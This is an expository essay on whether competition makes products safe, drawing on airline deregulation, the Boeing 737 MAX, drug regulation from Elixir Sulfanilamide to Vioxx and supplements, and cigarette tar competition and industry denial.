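Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Congress then phased out these controls. McKenzie and Shughart, in *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety*, emphasize that Congress freed only fares and entry and that the FAA's safety rules stayed in force. Deregulation therefore comes close to a natural experiment on price competition, although it covered every airline at once, leaving no comparison group.

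Studies of airline deregulation found little evidence for critics' fear that price competition would lead airlines to cut corners on safety. Rose extended the 1955–1977 trend in accidents per departure and found that later rates stayed close to it, although those for 1987–1990 were slightly above. McKenzie and Shughart allowed for traffic and for the number of inspectors and air traffic controllers, and found no detectable effect on deaths up to 1986. Comparing 1970–1978 with 1979–1985, two other researchers found that accidents per departure fell by 54% overall and that those caused by equipment failure fell by 71%. If airlines had been skimping on maintenance, accidents caused by equipment failure should have risen. Insurers seem to have agreed that flying had not become more dangerous. *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* (McKenzie, 1991) cites an estimate that deregulation had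 lowered their rates by 22%.

Data over a longer period are less reassuring. Savage projected the 1960–1978 trend forward to 1996. Deaths per passenger mile followed the trend until a run of bad crashes in the mid-1990s, but accidents per departure stopped falling around 1980 and ended well above the trend. Savage blames a lull in technology, since airlines were still flying the same Boeing 727s and DC-9s, and doubts that deregulation caused the lull. The Flight Safety Foundation (1991) credits training reforms of the 1970s for the excellent record of the early 1980s and describes an abrupt reversal after 1984. Trends in these years may therefore reflect old investments as much as new competition.

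New airlines are the weakest part of the case for deregulation. Between 1979 and 1986, a passenger's risk of dying on a flight was 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new ones. But the figure for new airlines is based on only three fatal crashes, and most studies that counted all accidents found new airlines no less safe.

Savage adds up the effects as follows.

| Effect of deregulation (Savage's estimates) | Change in deaths per year |
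|---|---|
| New airlines | +1.3 |
| Airlines in financial distress | +2.5 |
| Small commuter aircraft replacing jets | +5.2 to +8 |
| People flying instead of driving | −205 to −307 |

The last row outweighs all the others because flying is so much safer than driving, but it is also the hardest to estimate. McKenzie and a colleague calculated that deregulation prevented nearly 1,700 road deaths a year. Rose thinks that figure is based on an implausibly large shift from driving to flying, and McKenzie also gives a conservative estimate of 27. Even 27 is more than the 9 to 12 extra deaths in the air. Safety rules can likewise cause deaths if they raise ticket prices and people drive instead, as a Cato Institute article argues.

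Price competition doesn't seem to have made flying noticeably more dangerous, which is good evidence that competition doesn't always erode safety. But as with the railways, the safety rules stayed in force, so we can't tell from the record what airlines would have done without them.

In 1978 the FAA tightened its rules on pilot qualifications, training, maintenance and equipment for commuter airlines, which fly small aircraft on short routes. Their passengers' death rate fell by more than half between 1970–1978 and 1979–1985, mostly because there were fewer crashes from equipment failure, pilot error and bad weather, the causes that the new rules addressed. Savage attributes more of the improvement to the larger turboprop aircraft that the airlines bought to carry their growing traffic.

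The best evidence that enforcement mattered less than people think is that accidents didn't rise when the FAA enforced its own rules badly. As new airlines multiplied, the number of inspectors per airline fell from 4 in 1978 to 1.5 in 1985, and an FAA official admitted that routine inspections "were mostly left undone". Savage thinks the country may have been lucky, and also suggests that well-trained pilots and well-kept aircraft stay safe for some years after an airline starts to economize. In 1984 the FAA began a series of audits that led to large fines, which ended the period of weak enforcement before its long-term effects could be observed.

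### How airlines learn from one another

Aviation has a system for turning one company's accident into changes at every company. The US government built much of it in response to crashes that killed well-known people. According to Bauranov, the Department of Commerce began publishing all its accident reports after a 1931 crash killed Knute Rockne, a popular football coach. A crash that killed a senator in 1935 led to an independent Air Safety Board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents today, began work in 1967. It can't write rules or fine anyone, so it is free to criticize the FAA as well as the airline.

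If investigators find a fault that other aircraft may share, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive requiring every operator to correct the fault by a deadline. Regulators abroad do the same. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, investigators found that ice had disabled its speed sensors and that the pilots had then held the aircraft in a stall. Airbus replaced the sensors on all its A330s and A340s, and airlines around the world had to train their pilots to recover from stalls at high altitude.

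Crashes are too rare to reveal every danger, so the system also collects reports of near misses. Pilots won't report their own mistakes if they expect a penalty. McKenzie's figures show that the FAA received 559 near-miss reports in 1965 and 2,230 in 1968, the first year of a policy that gave immunity to those who reported. The policy ended in 1971, and in 1972 reports fell from 1,350 to 231, a drop too large and sudden to be explained by safer flying.

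Since 1976 pilots and controllers have been able to report in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it, so reports don't go straight to the FAA, which punishes violations. Airlines also pool flight data and voluntary reports through a program the FAA set up with them. Rivals have little to lose by sharing because they don't compete on safety, and each gains if the others avoid a crash that would frighten everyone's passengers. The market's failure to reward the safest airline may make sharing easier, since an airline that could sell its safety record would have a reason to keep its methods secret.

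US airlines had no passenger deaths in 10 of the past 15 years, according to Bauranov. But reports of close calls help only if someone acts on them. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB searched existing records and found 85 dangerously close encounters between helicopters and airliners there in just over three years.

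### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus began selling the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with engines that burned much less fuel. The following summer American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus. Boeing had been considering an entirely new design, which would have taken years longer. It instead put bigger engines on the 737, which dated from the 1960s, and called the result the 737 MAX.

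The new engines sat higher and farther forward, so in some maneuvers the nose tended to rise more than on earlier 737s. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, but left it dependent on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

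Pilots didn't know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had persuaded the FAA to leave it out of their manual. Airlines wanted an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the FAA required that training. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about how MCAS worked. Prosecutors charged one of them, and a jury acquitted him.

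The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who checked their own company's designs on the agency's behalf. It had delegated such work for decades, and could hardly have employed enough specialists to do it all itself. Air travel had become much safer under this arrangement, so delegation alone doesn't explain the failure. But important FAA officials didn't know how powerful MCAS had become, and the people best placed to tell them worked for Boeing.

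A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 after a bad sensor reading triggered MCAS, killing 189 people. The FAA told pilots how to respond to such a fault, and by December it had estimated that about 15 more aircraft could crash over the life of the fleet without a fix. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Investors were no more alarmed, and Boeing's shares reached a record high on March 1, 2019. Nine days later, a bad sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which crashed and killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346.

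China grounded the aircraft the next day, and dozens of other countries soon followed. American and Southwest kept flying theirs until the FAA grounded the MAX on March 13. The U.S. grounding lasted 20 months. The crisis cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, not counting canceled orders, and Boeing dismissed its chief executive. In 2021 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, most of it as compensation to airlines.

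These losses were enormous, but the risk of them didn't deter Boeing. On an order of 200 aircraft, a promise like the one to Southwest would put $200 million at stake. If a disaster could cost $20 billion, hiding MCAS to avoid simulator training looks unprofitable only when the chance of disaster is above 1%. Boeing's managers evidently thought it was far lower, and a large penalty can't make a company careful about a danger it has convinced itself is small.

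The market had failed before either crash. Airlines employ their own engineers and know far more than passengers do, but they were rewarding Boeing for low fuel and training costs. Lion Air did consider requiring simulator training in 2017, but Boeing employees talked it out of it. Dissatisfied airlines could not easily switch to Airbus, which had years of orders to fill.

The FAA failed too, first by certifying a system it didn't fully understand and then by leaving the aircraft in service after the Lion Air crash. But most of Boeing's losses came from the grounding, which stopped deliveries and left the company owing compensation to airlines. As with the DC-10, counting the whole loss as market discipline is misleading, because a regulator's order caused so much of it.

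In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems such as MCAS. Company employees can still do certification work on the FAA's behalf, but the FAA must approve them, and it is illegal for their managers to interfere with that work.

### The door plug and Boeing in 2026

Minutes after an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 left Portland, Oregon, on January 5, 2024, a panel that filled an unused door opening blew out. None of the 177 people on board died. The NTSB found that Boeing workers had removed the panel to repair rivets and that nobody had put back the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing had no record of the removal. The NTSB blamed Boeing for inadequate training and supervision and also faulted the FAA for failing to correct repeated problems with Boeing's paperwork.

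This was a manufacturing fault, so the new law on certifying designs was unlikely to prevent it. It counts more against the theory that companies learn from market punishment, because Boeing had just been through one of the most expensive safety failures in business history. The FAA responded by capping 737 MAX production at 38 a month, which gave Boeing a direct financial reason to satisfy inspectors.

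By late 2025 the FAA had raised the cap to 42 and let Boeing resume some of the final safety checks on its own aircraft. At the Justice Department's request, a judge had also dismissed the criminal case after Boeing agreed to a new $1.1 billion settlement. At the start of 2026, two versions of the MAX still lacked certification. Airlines had already returned to Boeing, partly because Airbus couldn't supply them any sooner, and in 2025 Boeing won more net orders than Airbus for the first time since 2018.

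## Medicines: products whose safety buyers cannot judge

A medicine can kill people without anyone realizing it, whereas an airliner crash is obvious. Sick people often get worse even when a drug has not harmed them, and often recover after taking a useless one, so neither patients nor their doctors can tell from a single case what a drug did. This makes a medicine close to a credence good, a product whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it.

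Even an experienced doctor learns little about rare dangers. If a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 1,000, a doctor who prescribes it to 200 people has an 82% chance of seeing no case at all. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a trial needs n patients, where

1 − 0.999^n = 0.95

which makes n about 3,000. That is enough only if the illness almost never occurs without the drug. Otherwise the trial has to compare people who take the drug with people who don't, and it needs far more of them. In each row below, the drug causes 1 extra case per 1,000 patients.

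| How common the illness is without the drug | Patients needed to detect the extra cases |
|---|---|
| Almost unknown | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 326,000 |

The last two rows assume two groups of equal size, the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Companies typically test a new drug on a few thousand people before selling it, so even an honest company can easily miss a danger of this size. If 10 million people then take the drug, it harms 10,000 of them.

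### From labels to proof of safety

Before 1906, American companies could sell almost any mixture as medicine and keep its ingredients secret. Some syrups for teething babies contained morphine. The drug stopped babies from crying, so parents had reason to buy the syrups again, which gave companies a reason to keep using a dangerous ingredient. Some information came from private sources, including magazines that exposed fraudulent remedies and the American Medical Association (AMA), which began evaluating drugs for its members in 1905.

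The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned false labels and made companies disclose certain ingredients, including alcohol, opium and cocaine. USP, an organization that sets quality standards for medicines, points out that the act gave the government no authority to review products before they went on sale.

In 1937 S. E. Massengill, a Tennessee company, decided to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that patients had safely taken in tablet form for infections. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, although medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys (Ballentine 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The medicine, called Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's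 *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

Massengill had a good reputation to lose. A doctor who had lost six patients still called it a "great and reputable" firm. A few cheap animal tests would have protected that reputation, but the company doesn't seem to have suspected that it needed them.

The AMA's laboratory, a private body, identified the poison and warned the public. Massengill asked for the product back, but its first telegrams didn't mention that the drug was deadly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that enforced the 1906 law, insisted on a stronger message and assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to track down the drug. It could seize the drug only because "elixir" implied that the liquid contained alcohol, which it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the sale would have been legal.

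The searchers recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons, and patients drank the other six. If patients had drunk the whole batch, more than 4,000 might have died at the same rate per gallon.

According to the FDA, a bill to replace the 1906 law had been stuck in Congress for five years. The deaths led Congress to pass it in 1938. Under this mild form of pre-market approval, companies had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, and could sell it unless the FDA objected within 180 days. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* describes how the law turned the FDA from an agency that mainly confiscated adulterated drugs into one that oversaw how companies evaluated new ones.

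### Thalidomide and proof that drugs work

A German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for nausea in pregnancy. It caused severe deformities, often missing or shortened limbs, in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Such deformities are normally very rare, so this was the easiest kind of side effect to detect. Even so, doctors took about four years to identify the cause.

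An American company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better evidence until the news from Europe arrived. The 1938 law therefore kept the drug off the American market, although the company had already given it to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called research. An article from the Cato Institute (2024) argues that the FDA would probably have approved thalidomide in the end, and cites two drug researchers who think the stricter 1962 law wouldn't have stopped it either. They may be right about the tests of the time. But Kelsey's delay worked because patients in other countries were already taking the drug, so the same approach couldn't work for every country.

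The 1962 law mostly addressed a different problem, expensive new drugs of doubtful value. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating these drugs, and a former medical director at a drug company told his committee that the industry sold many of its failures. By the time doctors found out that a product was useless, he said, the company had two new ones to replace it. Thalidomide gave Kefauver's stalled reforms the support they needed. The law required companies to prove that a drug worked before selling it, abolished the 180-day limit, and gave the FDA control over trials on people.

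### The case against pre-market approval

A regulator can kill people by approving a bad drug or by delaying a good one. Congress and the press are likely to blame an official for a bad drug, since its victims can be identified. Patients who die waiting for a good drug, and their families, may never learn that it existed. Officials therefore have a reason to be more cautious than patients would want.

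Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure the cost. He counted drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–1962 and 16.1 a year in 1963–1970. As in his later work on cars, he built a counterfactual from the years before the law, using an equation of the form

new drugs = a + b·(prescriptions sold) + c·(spending on doctors) − k·(drugs already introduced)

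The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so Peltzman attributed the whole drop to the law. A comparison with Britain provides a check on that conclusion. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–1961, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–1971.

Losing these drugs would have been no loss if they were useless. Peltzman therefore estimated consumer surplus, the difference between what a drug is worth to buyers and what they pay for it. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, this is

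½ × (price at which sales would stop − actual price) × quantity

By this measure, the new drugs introduced in a single year were worth $51.9 million a year to buyers before the law and $9.9 million a year after it. Buyers lose the $42 million difference every year the drugs would have been in use. At an interest rate of 10%, those yearly losses have a present value of about $420 million, and each year under the law added another loss of that size.

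Peltzman found no sign in sales data that exaggerated advertising had led buyers to overvalue drugs before the 1962 law. If it had, sales should have fallen as doctors learned the truth, but drugs introduced in 1960–1962 had an average market share of 8.3% both one year and three years after launch. He also reasoned that if the law had screened out bad drugs, the drugs introduced after it should have been more likely to appear on the lists of those that states would pay for under public assistance. They were less likely to appear in both states he checked. Illinois listed 31% of the older drugs and 27% of the later ones, and California listed 43% and 29%. Peltzman concluded that the law cost patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions would have.

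Others have tried to count the deaths from delay. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug on sale in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol later proved to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use, which shows why a regulator might wait. But other drugs of the same type did prove valuable, so Wardell was right that delay led to deaths.

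The best evidence on delay comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, which shortened reviews considerably. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved at least 140,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved dangerous had caused the loss of at most 56,000. Also in 2008, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Faster review therefore did some harm, but on Philipson's estimates the benefits were larger. More recently, *Peltzman Revisited* found that accelerating the approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

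Peltzman also questioned whether patients need a doctor's permission to buy medicine. In a 1987 study he compared countries that enforced prescription requirements with countries that didn't, and found no sign that enforcement reduced deaths from poisoning or infectious disease. Poisoning deaths were, if anything, higher where governments enforced the rule, perhaps because patients under a doctor's care take stronger drugs. However, countries that enforce such rules probably differ from the rest in many other ways.

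### What the critics of Peltzman found

The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's equation accounts for this drop, but it has four coefficients estimated from only 15 years of data, so a good fit isn't surprising. The later average of 16.1 is 40% below the pre-law figure of 27 and 61% below the 1951–1962 average.

The decline also occurred abroad. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared new drugs per dollar of research in the United States and Britain. Between the early and late 1960s, this measure fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain, where the rules were looser. If the causes of Britain's drop also operated in the United States, American rules were responsible for the remaining halving. That is still a large effect, and Peltzman argues that the British comparison understates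 it because British companies also designed drugs for the American market. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, a site that argues against FDA approval, cites a 1981 study by Wiggins that used more years of data and also found fewer new drugs and higher costs. The law probably reduced innovation, though by less than Peltzman thought.

His claim that few bad drugs existed is harder to defend. The 1962 law also required the FDA to review drugs it had cleared since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 the agency had dealt with 3,443 products and found 1,051 ineffective. Nearly a third had therefore been on sale, some for decades, without good evidence that they worked.

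Peltzman missed many of these partly because he left out combinations of existing drugs, which far outnumbered new ingredients and drew heavy criticism from the AMA's experts. His method also assumes that doctors learn a drug's true value within four years. If a medicine is a credence good, its sales may hold steady only because nobody can tell whether it works.

He had a partial answer to this. He found that 16 drugs from 1960–1962 that the AMA's experts considered ineffective or poor value lost an average of 13% of their market share a year, so doctors were evidently learning something. But at that rate a drug takes five years to lose half its share, and these drugs started with a slightly larger share than the average new drug.

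Carpenter's more basic objection is that approval helps create the market Peltzman measured. Patients will take an unfamiliar drug, and insurers will pay for it, because they trust that someone independent has checked the evidence. Without that trust, buyers might distrust all new drugs, as in Akerlof's market for used cars, and companies with good drugs would struggle to sell them.

Peltzman had considered this possibility. If the 1962 law had increased confidence, new drugs should have sold better at the same price, but their average share of the markets they entered fell from 10.7% to 6.4%. This is evidence that the efficacy rule did not quickly increase confidence. It can't test Carpenter's larger claim, because the FDA checked safety both before and after the law, and nobody has observed a modern drug market without such checks.

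### What recalls cost shareholders

Even if buyers can't judge a drug's safety, companies might fear the losses that follow when a danger is discovered. In 1985, Gregg Jarrell and Peltzman studied drug and car recalls and found that shareholders lost far more than the recalls cost. *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* (Jovanovic, 2020) puts their estimate of the loss at twelve times the direct cost. Jarrell and Peltzman also found that competitors' shares fell, which suggested that one company's bad product damages the whole industry's reputation.

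Later studies challenged both findings. In 1988, three economists corrected the data on car recalls and found little evidence of any loss. *The Economic Side Effects of Dangerous Drug Announcements* (Dranove and Olsen, 1994) found that drug recalls in the 1970s and 1980s hurt only the company responsible. Recalls in the early 1960s had lowered share prices across the industry, but not sales of other drugs or the shares of European companies that did little business in the United States. Investors apparently feared stricter American regulation rather than a loss of public trust.

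A drug's withdrawal may even benefit its maker's competitors. Zhang (2006), in *The Financial and Market Impact of Catastrophic Product Failure*, studied the withdrawals of Rezulin, a diabetes drug, and Baycol, a cholesterol drug. The makers' share prices and the sales of their other brands fell, while sales of rival drugs rose. Drug companies therefore have a better incentive to be safe than airlines do, since they lose little from their rivals' mistakes and can gain from being the safer choice.

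Even a large fall in a drug company's share price is not a penalty for harming patients. *Wealth effect of drug withdrawals on firms and their competitors* (2002) found that companies lost more market value when they abandoned a drug late in clinical trials than when they withdrew one already on sale. Far fewer patients take a drug during trials, so investors must have been reacting mainly to lost future profits. The prospect of such a loss can make a company reluctant to admit a problem.

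Kim (2023) found that drug companies under more short-term pressure from investors were slower to recall drugs than other companies, even when both sold the same drug. Their patients reported 10% to 48% more adverse events. Competition can have a similar effect. A study of 939 recalls at 64 firms, described in the trade publication Drug Discovery and Development, found that makers of generic drugs had more serious manufacturing recalls when they faced more competitors. Patients can't see how well a company maintains its factory, so price competition gives it a reason to spend less on maintenance.

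Much of the information that investors react to comes from the regulator. *The Effect of FDA Advisories on Branded Pharmaceutical Firms' Valuations* (Conti, Huskamp and Berndt, 2011) found that a company's shares fell by an average of 3% in three days and 11% in five after the FDA issued a safety advisory, according to the passage quoted in Reason (2011). The market alone does not deserve credit for that penalty, as was also the case with the grounding of the 737 MAX.

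Jovanovic concludes that reputation is too weak to produce the right level of quality even if Jarrell and Peltzman's twelvefold estimate is correct. His data come from makers of transportation equipment, but there is no obvious reason to expect reputation to work better for medicines.

### Vioxx

The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in 1999. Its selling point was safety, since it caused fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers. By 2003 it was earning about $2.5 billion a year.

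In 2000 a Merck trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller. Patients on Vioxx had 20 heart attacks, and those on naproxen had 4. The published paper reported only 17 of the 20, an omission that the journal's editors criticized five years later. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't rule this out, but to account for the whole difference naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

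The FDA had these results by the end of 2000. It had no power to impose a new warning and negotiated with Merck over the wording until April 2002. Doctors could also read the published figures, and many kept prescribing Vioxx.

Merck withdrew Vioxx on September 30, 2004, after another of its own trials found that the drug roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. This time Merck had compared Vioxx with a placebo, hoping to show that it prevents growths in the colon and so could be sold for a new use. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Heart disease is common, so hardly any of those patients could have known that Vioxx was the cause.

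Merck's shares lost 27% of their value, or about $27 billion, in a day. In 2007 the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion, about two years of Vioxx sales, to settle most of the American lawsuits. Fear of such losses may make companies more careful with their next drug, but it didn't lead Merck to stop selling Vioxx in 2000, when stopping meant giving up billions at once to avoid a danger it could still explain away.

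The approval process failed here too, because the FDA had judged the drug on trials that were too small and too short to settle the question. Congress responded in 2007 by letting the agency order further studies and new warnings after a drug goes on sale.

### Dietary supplements since 1994

Under a 1994 law, American companies can sell vitamins, herbs and other dietary supplements without pre-market approval. They do not have to prove that a supplement is safe or that it works, and the FDA has to show that it is dangerous before removing it.

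Ephedra, a stimulant in many diet pills, was the main test of this system. The FDA began warning about it in the 1990s but didn't ban it until 2004, by which time it had reports of 155 deaths. Metabolife, a leading seller, had received more than 14,000 customer complaints before it handed them over to the government in 2002. Each customer knew only about their own case, and Metabolife, which could look at all the complaints together, made money from selling the pills.

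Buyers can't be sure what a supplement contains either. Between 2007 and 2016 the FDA identified 776 supplements that contained hidden drugs, mostly products for sexual performance, weight loss or muscle building. Some probably sold well because the hidden drug worked. In 2023 Pieter Cohen and colleagues tested 25 brands of melatonin gummies, a sleep aid, and found that 22 had inaccurate labels. In those that contained melatonin, the amount ranged from 74% to 347% of the labeled amount.

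USP and other private organizations test and certify supplements for a fee and let companies print a seal on the bottle, but most products don't carry one.

A 2015 study led by Andrew Geller, of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, estimated that supplements send about 23,000 Americans to emergency rooms each year. Prescription drugs send many times more, despite pre-market approval, because they are more powerful and sicker people take them. The injury figures therefore don't show that approval would make supplements much safer. The evidence on contents and labels is clearer and suggests that thirty years of competition haven't made accurate labeling normal in the products researchers have checked.

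### Faster approval in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has recently moved toward its critics' position. In June 2025 it announced vouchers that promise selected companies a decision in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. In February 2026 its leaders said that one good clinical trial, with supporting evidence, would normally be enough to approve a drug, where the agency had traditionally expected two. The law had allowed approval on this basis since 1997, and the FDA had often accepted a single trial for cancer and rare-disease drugs.

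With the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in one trial, and a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing to work in two independent trials. Approving a drug after one trial gets good drugs to patients sooner, and supporting evidence, such as a convincing biological explanation, can make up for some of the missing evidence from a second trial. But a second trial of the same size also doubles the number of people in whom a side effect might appear, and even two trials are usually too small to detect a side effect that affects 1 patient in 1,000.

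## Cigarettes: harm that appears decades after purchase

Lung cancer usually appears several decades after a smoker's first cigarette, and most smokers never get it. By one British estimate, about 16% of men who keep smoking die of it before age 75. Heart disease and other lung diseases kill many more, and smoking kills at least half of lifelong smokers.

A pack a day for 40 years is about 290,000 cigarettes, often of several brands, so neither the smoker nor a doctor can tell whose product caused the disease. Nicotine is also addictive, so a customer who learns of the danger may be unable to quit. If buyers take 30 years to find out about the harm, then at the 10% interest rate used earlier, the premium required by the reputation formula is about 16 times what the company saves by cheating.

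### The tar derby

In 1950, researchers in the United States and Britain published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. Six companies sold nearly all American cigarettes. As a group they would have done best if nobody had mentioned the subject, but several built their advertising around it.

John Calfee, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency that polices advertising, later explained why. As Calfee (1985), in *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970*, points out, a company that frightens smokers bears only part of the cost, because its rivals lose customers too. Suppose it has a share s of the market, its advertisements shrink total sales by a fraction m, and they bring it an extra fraction d of the market from its rivals. It gains if

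d > s·m

If m is 5% and d is 1%, a company with 6% of the market grows to 6.7% of the original total, and a company with 35% shrinks to 34.25%.

In 1952 P. Lorillard, which had 6% of the market, introduced Kent, a filter brand it advertised as "the greatest health protection in cigarette history". Philip Morris promised to take the fear out of smoking. Calfee notes in *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* that all four smaller companies used such advertisements and the two largest never did. Cigarette sales per head had risen almost every year since 1931, but fell 3% in 1953 and another 6% in 1954. The only company to sell more in 1954 was Brown & Williamson, one of the smallest, which concentrated on filters.

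News about cancer would have reduced sales anyway, so the advertisements can't have caused the whole drop. Calfee's best evidence is that sales rose quickly in 1957–1959, when the medical news was worse but advertisers no longer mentioned disease. However, smokers in those years also had many more filter brands to reassure them.

Advertisers had stopped mentioning disease because 1955 FTC guidelines barred references to throats, lungs and doctors, and allowed claims about tar only with scientific proof. For the next two years hardly anyone published tar measurements, and companies weakened their filters to improve the flavor. Kent cigarettes produced six times as much tar in a 1955 test as in 1952.

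*Consumer Reports* and *Reader's Digest* exposed this in 1957. The companies then competed to advertise the lowest tar and nicotine figures, in what became known as the tar derby. Average nicotine per cigarette fell from 2.76 milligrams in 1957 to 1.82 in 1959, and tar fell at roughly the same rate. Neither had changed much in the preceding decades.

Early in 1960 the FTC persuaded all six companies to stop advertising tar figures. It had decided to treat any such figure as a health claim and to require evidence that lower tar reduced disease. Lung cancer develops so slowly that nobody could have produced such evidence for many years. *Reader's Digest* tested filters again in 1961 and 1963 and found no improvement. The FTC reversed its policy in 1966.

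Calfee concludes that competition was making cigarettes safer until regulators stopped it. The sequence of events supports him, but the FTC had reasons to distrust the claims. Time's *Those Cigarette Claims* reported that five of the ten major filter brands each claimed to filter best, and a congressman who had investigated the subject complained that nobody knew the true figures. Peeler blames the lack of a standard test. Duke University Libraries' *A "Safer" Cigarette, 1950s–2010s* adds that Kent's original filter contained a particularly dangerous kind of asbestos. Smokers had no way of knowing this, and tar figures would not have revealed it.

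### Low-tar cigarettes

The FTC began running its own tar tests in 1967, using a machine that took one two-second puff a minute. Companies then put tiny holes in their filters, so that the machine drew in air along with the smoke. Smokers covered the holes with their lips or fingers, often without realizing it, and took bigger or faster puffs to get the nicotine they were used to, so they also inhaled more tar than the machine measured.

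The National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 13* (2001) concludes that people who chose to switch to weaker brands made up for all the missing nicotine. Company documents show that manufacturers expected this and designed the cigarettes to allow it. They designed for the test, as carmakers did when they strengthened only the driver's side.

*Cigarette tar yields in relation to mortality from lung cancer* (Harris, Thun and colleagues, 2004) followed about 940,000 Americans from 1982 to 1988. The table shows the risk of dying of lung cancer relative to that of smokers of medium-tar filter brands, adjusted for differences such as age, education and diet.

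| Brand smoked in 1982 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, 22 mg of tar or more | 1.44 | 1.64 |
| Filter, 15–21 mg | 1 | 1 |
| Filter, 8–14 mg | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| Filter, 7 mg or less | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| None (had quit by age 35) | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The small differences among the filter brands could easily be due to chance. Calfee's claim that lung cancer deaths fell roughly in proportion to tar was wrong for low-tar brands.

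The evidence is more favorable to the tar derby itself. It took place before ventilated filters, and much of the shift was away from strong unfiltered cigarettes, for which the table does show a difference. *Systematic review with meta-analysis of the epidemiological evidence in the 1900s* also finds that people who smoked only filter cigarettes had a 31% lower risk than those who smoked only unfiltered ones. Its lead author has advised tobacco companies, and Harris has testified for smokers suing them, but their figures agree on this point.

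The National Cancer Institute is more skeptical. Smokers' lung cancer risk rose between two large studies begun more than twenty years apart, even though tar ratings had fallen sharply, and differences in how much and how long people had smoked didn't explain the rise. Filters may have reduced the risk somewhat while other changes in cigarettes or smoking habits increased it.

Switching cigarettes also did harm if it replaced quitting. Men in Harris's study who had quit between the ages of 35 and 54 had 0.23 times the lung cancer risk of medium-tar smokers. On the study's figures, moving 100 men from unfiltered to filter cigarettes would reduce total lung cancer deaths if fewer than about 36 of them would otherwise have quit. Moving 100 men from medium-tar to "light" cigarettes would increase deaths if even one of them would otherwise have quit. Companies aimed light brands at smokers who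 were thinking of quitting.

The government shares the blame, as Reason's *More Co-Conspirators in the Light Cigarette 'Fraud'* argues, because the misleading numbers came from its own test. From 1970 the companies printed them in every advertisement under an agreement with the FTC. They could use words such as "light" on American packs until 2010.

### Joint denial

In December 1953, while their advertisements were still frightening smokers, the heads of the leading tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. According to the firm's notes, the companies volunteered that their own advertising had helped create the health problem and said they would try to do something about it.

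On January 4, 1954, most of the industry published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. The companies said that they believed their products were not injurious and that they put people's health above every other business consideration. They promised to pay for independent research, and over the next four decades their research council spent roughly $300 million. Some of the science was respectable, but much of it had little to do with whether cigarettes cause cancer. An executive at Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo describing the strategy.

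The government sued the companies in 1999 under a law against organized crime, and Judge Kessler ruled against them in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006). According to Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO Win Against Tobacco* (2009), she found that over about fifty years various defendants had suppressed research and destroyed documents to protect their public positions on disease, addiction and low-tar cigarettes.

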